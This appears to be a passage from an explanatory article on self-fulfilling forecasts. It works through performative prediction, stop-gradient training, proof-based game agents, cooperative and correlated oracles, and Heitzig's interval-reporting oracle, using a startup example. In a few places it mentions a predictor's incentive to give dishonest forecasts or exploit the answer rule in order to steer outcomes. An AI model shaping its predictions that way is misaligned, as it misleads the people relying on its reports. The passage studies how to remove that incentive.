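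For a single forecast and squared error, there is exactly one stable forecast if the response shrinks the distance between any two forecasts by a fixed factor, as the pollster's does. The startup's response violates this condition near 0.8, where raising the forecast by 0.01 raises the probability by almost 0.012. For more complicated models, *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that if predictions have strong effects, a single stable model may not exist or may be PPAD-hard to find. It therefore considers random mixtures of models, which only have to be stable on average. Perdomo proves that randomized forecasts that pass a suitable collection of tests to within ε are stable to within 2ε.

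One way to remove the incentive to be dishonest is to ignore the forecast's effect on the outcome during training. Treutlein and Hudson study this approach in *Stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions*. If training treats the probability q as fixed when it adjusts the forecast p, the average squared error changes at the rate 2(p − q), which is zero only when p = q. So training can settle only on a correct forecast. In the startup example, it settles on 0.1 if it starts below 0.8 and on 0.9 if it starts above, so whoever sets the starting point still chooses between likely failure and likely success.

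### Rules with only one solution

Agents that act on proofs can avoid multiple solutions, because the modal fixed-point theorem guarantees a unique solution if the unknown behaviour appears in the rule only inside provability boxes. Suppose each player in the coordination game chooses A if Peano arithmetic proves that the other chooses A, and otherwise chooses B. These players are FairBots with A in place of cooperation, so both choose A and get 2. They need no oracle and don't have to agree on a fixed point.

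The designers still have to choose a rule. If each player instead chooses B when it finds a proof that the other chooses B, and otherwise chooses A, both choose B and get 1. If the designers pick different rules, so that player 1 follows the first and player 2 the second, the players act like DupocBot against CupodBot. Player 1 chooses B, player 2 chooses A, and both get nothing. This solution is unique, but it is not an equilibrium of the coordination game.

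These rules also don't let agents randomize. In the only equilibrium of Matching Pennies, both players randomize, so when two such agents play it, one of them would always rather have chosen differently.

### Oracles that aim for better equilibria

Another remedy is to keep the oracle but restrict which equilibrium it can choose. The forum post *Distributed Cooperation* describes a procedure for reaching a Pareto-optimal outcome, one where no player could be made better off without making another worse off. The post credits the idea to researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and calls an oracle that chooses such outcomes a "cooperative oracle".

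1. Divide the space of all combinations of mixed strategies into small cells, and use the payoffs at a cell's centre for the whole cell.
2. Each player ranks the cells by their own payoff. If one cell is better than another for some player and worse for none, every player ranks it higher.
3. Each player has a rule for responding to any proposed combination, and the rule must meet Kakutani's conditions. A player rules out a cell if the rule rejects every point in it.
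4. In each round, a random number generator divides the cells that are already out among the players. Each player changes their rule so that it still rules out their share, and also rules out their lowest-ranked remaining cells if they can.
5. The rounds continue until one cell is left.

The players must divide the work in step 4 because a single player cannot reject everything. If the others hold their strategies fixed, Kakutani's theorem guarantees that the player's rule accepts some point. The post proves that as long as at least two cells remain, the eliminated cells can be divided among the players so that one of them can eliminate another. The last cell is Pareto-optimal among the cells, because every player would have ranked an improvement higher and kept it longer. In the coordination game, the last cell is the one closest to both players choosing A.

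A commenter found a flaw in the use of centres. Suppose the last cell gives three players 2, 2 and 3. Another cell's centre might give them 100, 100 and 2.9999999, which is slightly worse for the third player, but a point close to that centre might give 100, 100 and 3. Making the cells smaller does not necessarily help. A reply suggested a weaker goal, that no outcome should be better for *everyone* by more than some small amount δ. This would also make the tie-breaking in step 2 unnecessary.

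Even if the procedure worked perfectly, Pareto optimality would not always determine the outcome. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the outcome where only one player defects is Pareto-optimal, because any change would hurt the defector. The players also have to follow the same procedure, share random numbers and know which cells the others have ruled out, so they need a good deal of coordination before they start.

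A correlated oracle relaxes a different requirement, that answers be drawn independently for each question, as they are with an ordinary reflective oracle. In the coordination game, it could flip one coin and tell both players to choose A or both to choose B. A player told to choose A knows the other was told the same, so neither gains by disobeying. Each gets 1.5 on average, compared with 2/3 when they randomize independently. Game theorists call this a correlated equilibrium.

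Letting the players coordinate on a shared coin flip adds equilibria, since the coin can have any bias, but it also makes the set of equilibria convex. The conditions for a correlated equilibrium are linear in the probabilities, so given a payoff table, a program can quickly find the equilibrium with the highest total payoff. In the coordination game, both players choose A in that equilibrium. But somebody has to decide what to maximize. If one player preferred A and the other B, the answer would depend on how much weight each player's payoff received.

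### Reporting a set of probabilities

A simple way to get a unique forecast is to ask how likely the event would be if nobody saw it. In Heitzig's example, this probability is 0.4, but if the founder reads that forecast, her chance of success falls to 0.31. Heitzig objects that the question assumes nobody sees the forecast, which becomes false as soon as the founder reads it.

Heitzig proposes that the oracle report a set C of probabilities instead. Let f(C) be the probability of success if the oracle announces C, so that f({p}) = g(p), and let f(∅) be the probability if it declines to answer. Requiring only that f(C) belong to C would still leave someone to choose between {0.1} and {0.9}, since both meet the requirement and neither contains a smaller set that does. The set of all probabilities from 0 to 1 always meets it too, but gives the founder no information.

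The stronger requirement allows for a reader who narrows the answer down. Let F(C) be the set of all values f(C′), where C′ is any subset of C, including the empty set. Heitzig requires C = F(C), so whichever part of C the reader acts on, the result is in C, and every value in C can come about in this way. A larger C has more subsets, so F preserves the order of inclusion, whatever f is. The Knaster–Tarski theorem therefore applies and gives a smallest solution:

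1. Call a set C closed if F(C) ⊆ C. The set of all probabilities is closed, so there is at least one.
2. Let L be the intersection of all closed sets.
3. If C is closed, then L ⊆ C, so F(L) ⊆ F(C) ⊆ C. This holds for every closed C, so F(L) ⊆ L.
4. Applying F to both sides gives F(F(L)) ⊆ F(L), so F(L) is closed too, and therefore L ⊆ F(L).
5. So L = F(L). Every other solution is closed and therefore contains L.

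Unlike Brouwer's theorem, this argument does not need continuity, and the rule determines the oracle's answer uniquely. The answer is never empty, because it always contains f(∅). If the forecast has no effect on the event, the answer is a single number.

The smallest set can be awkward to report. Heitzig assumes that the founder responds to the midpoint of the announced range, and that a wide range pulls her chance of success back towards 0.4. The smallest set then fills the range from 0.10 to about 0.26 and has scattered isolated points up to 0.40. Heitzig therefore also considers a version in which the answer must be an interval, and proves a simple formula for it under two conditions:

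- Monotonicity: g is continuous, and a higher forecast never lowers the probability.
- No overshoot: announcing a range never produces a probability outside the range of reactions to the single values in it.

One end of the interval is then the probability without an answer, and the other is the limit of the sequence produced by applying g repeatedly to that probability. For the startup, the sequence is 0.40, 0.31, 0.23, 0.17, 0.14, 0.12, 0.11 and so on, with limit 0.1, so the oracle reports the interval from 0.1 to 0.4.

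Heitzig's own formula for the founder's response to ranges breaks the second condition. For example, announcing a range from 0.95 to 1 gives a probability of 0.927, although every single value in the range would give at least 0.933. The interval is still the same in this case, because if the oracle announces any range between 0.1 and 0.4, the result is an average of 0.4 and a number between 0.1 and 0.31, which lies inside the interval. The smallest set has isolated points because a set, unlike an interval, need not contain the values between its members. Heitzig attributes these points to overshooting, but no range inside this interval overshoots.

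The rule discards a lot of information. The founder isn't told that forecasts of 0.8 and 0.9 would also have been correct. Heitzig defends this by arguing that someone who starts from 0.4 and keeps revising the forecast would never reach them. The oracle may also report an interval when there is only one correct forecast. If g(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p and the probability without an answer is 0.4, the interval runs from 0.4 to 0.6, although the only correct single forecast is 0.6.

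An alternative rule, which Heitzig calls "even-handed", reports the smallest solution that contains the baseline and every correct single forecast. For the startup, it gives the interval from 0.1 to 0.9, which is much vaguer but does not hide the possibility of success. The choice of rule affects the founder's chance of success, which by Heitzig's formula is about 22% if the oracle announces 0.1 to 0.4 and about 41% if it announces 0.1 to 0.9. Whoever adopts the rule now makes this choice instead of the oracle.

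The answer also depends heavily on what the probability would be without an answer. If both conditions hold and this probability is 0.79, the interval runs from 0.1 to 0.79, but at 0.81 it runs from 0.81 to 0.9. An oracle that always answers has no direct evidence about what happens when it doesn't, and it sees the result of only one announcement each time. Heitzig leaves open how to estimate the reactions the oracle doesn't observe.

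To keep the predictor from exploiting this, Heitzig would have a neural network estimate f for each possible announcement and a separate, fixed search procedure use the estimates to find the smallest solution. Training would reward the network only for accurate estimates, regardless of which solution the search reached. If the ends of the interval are rounded outwards to hundredths, the search always finishes.
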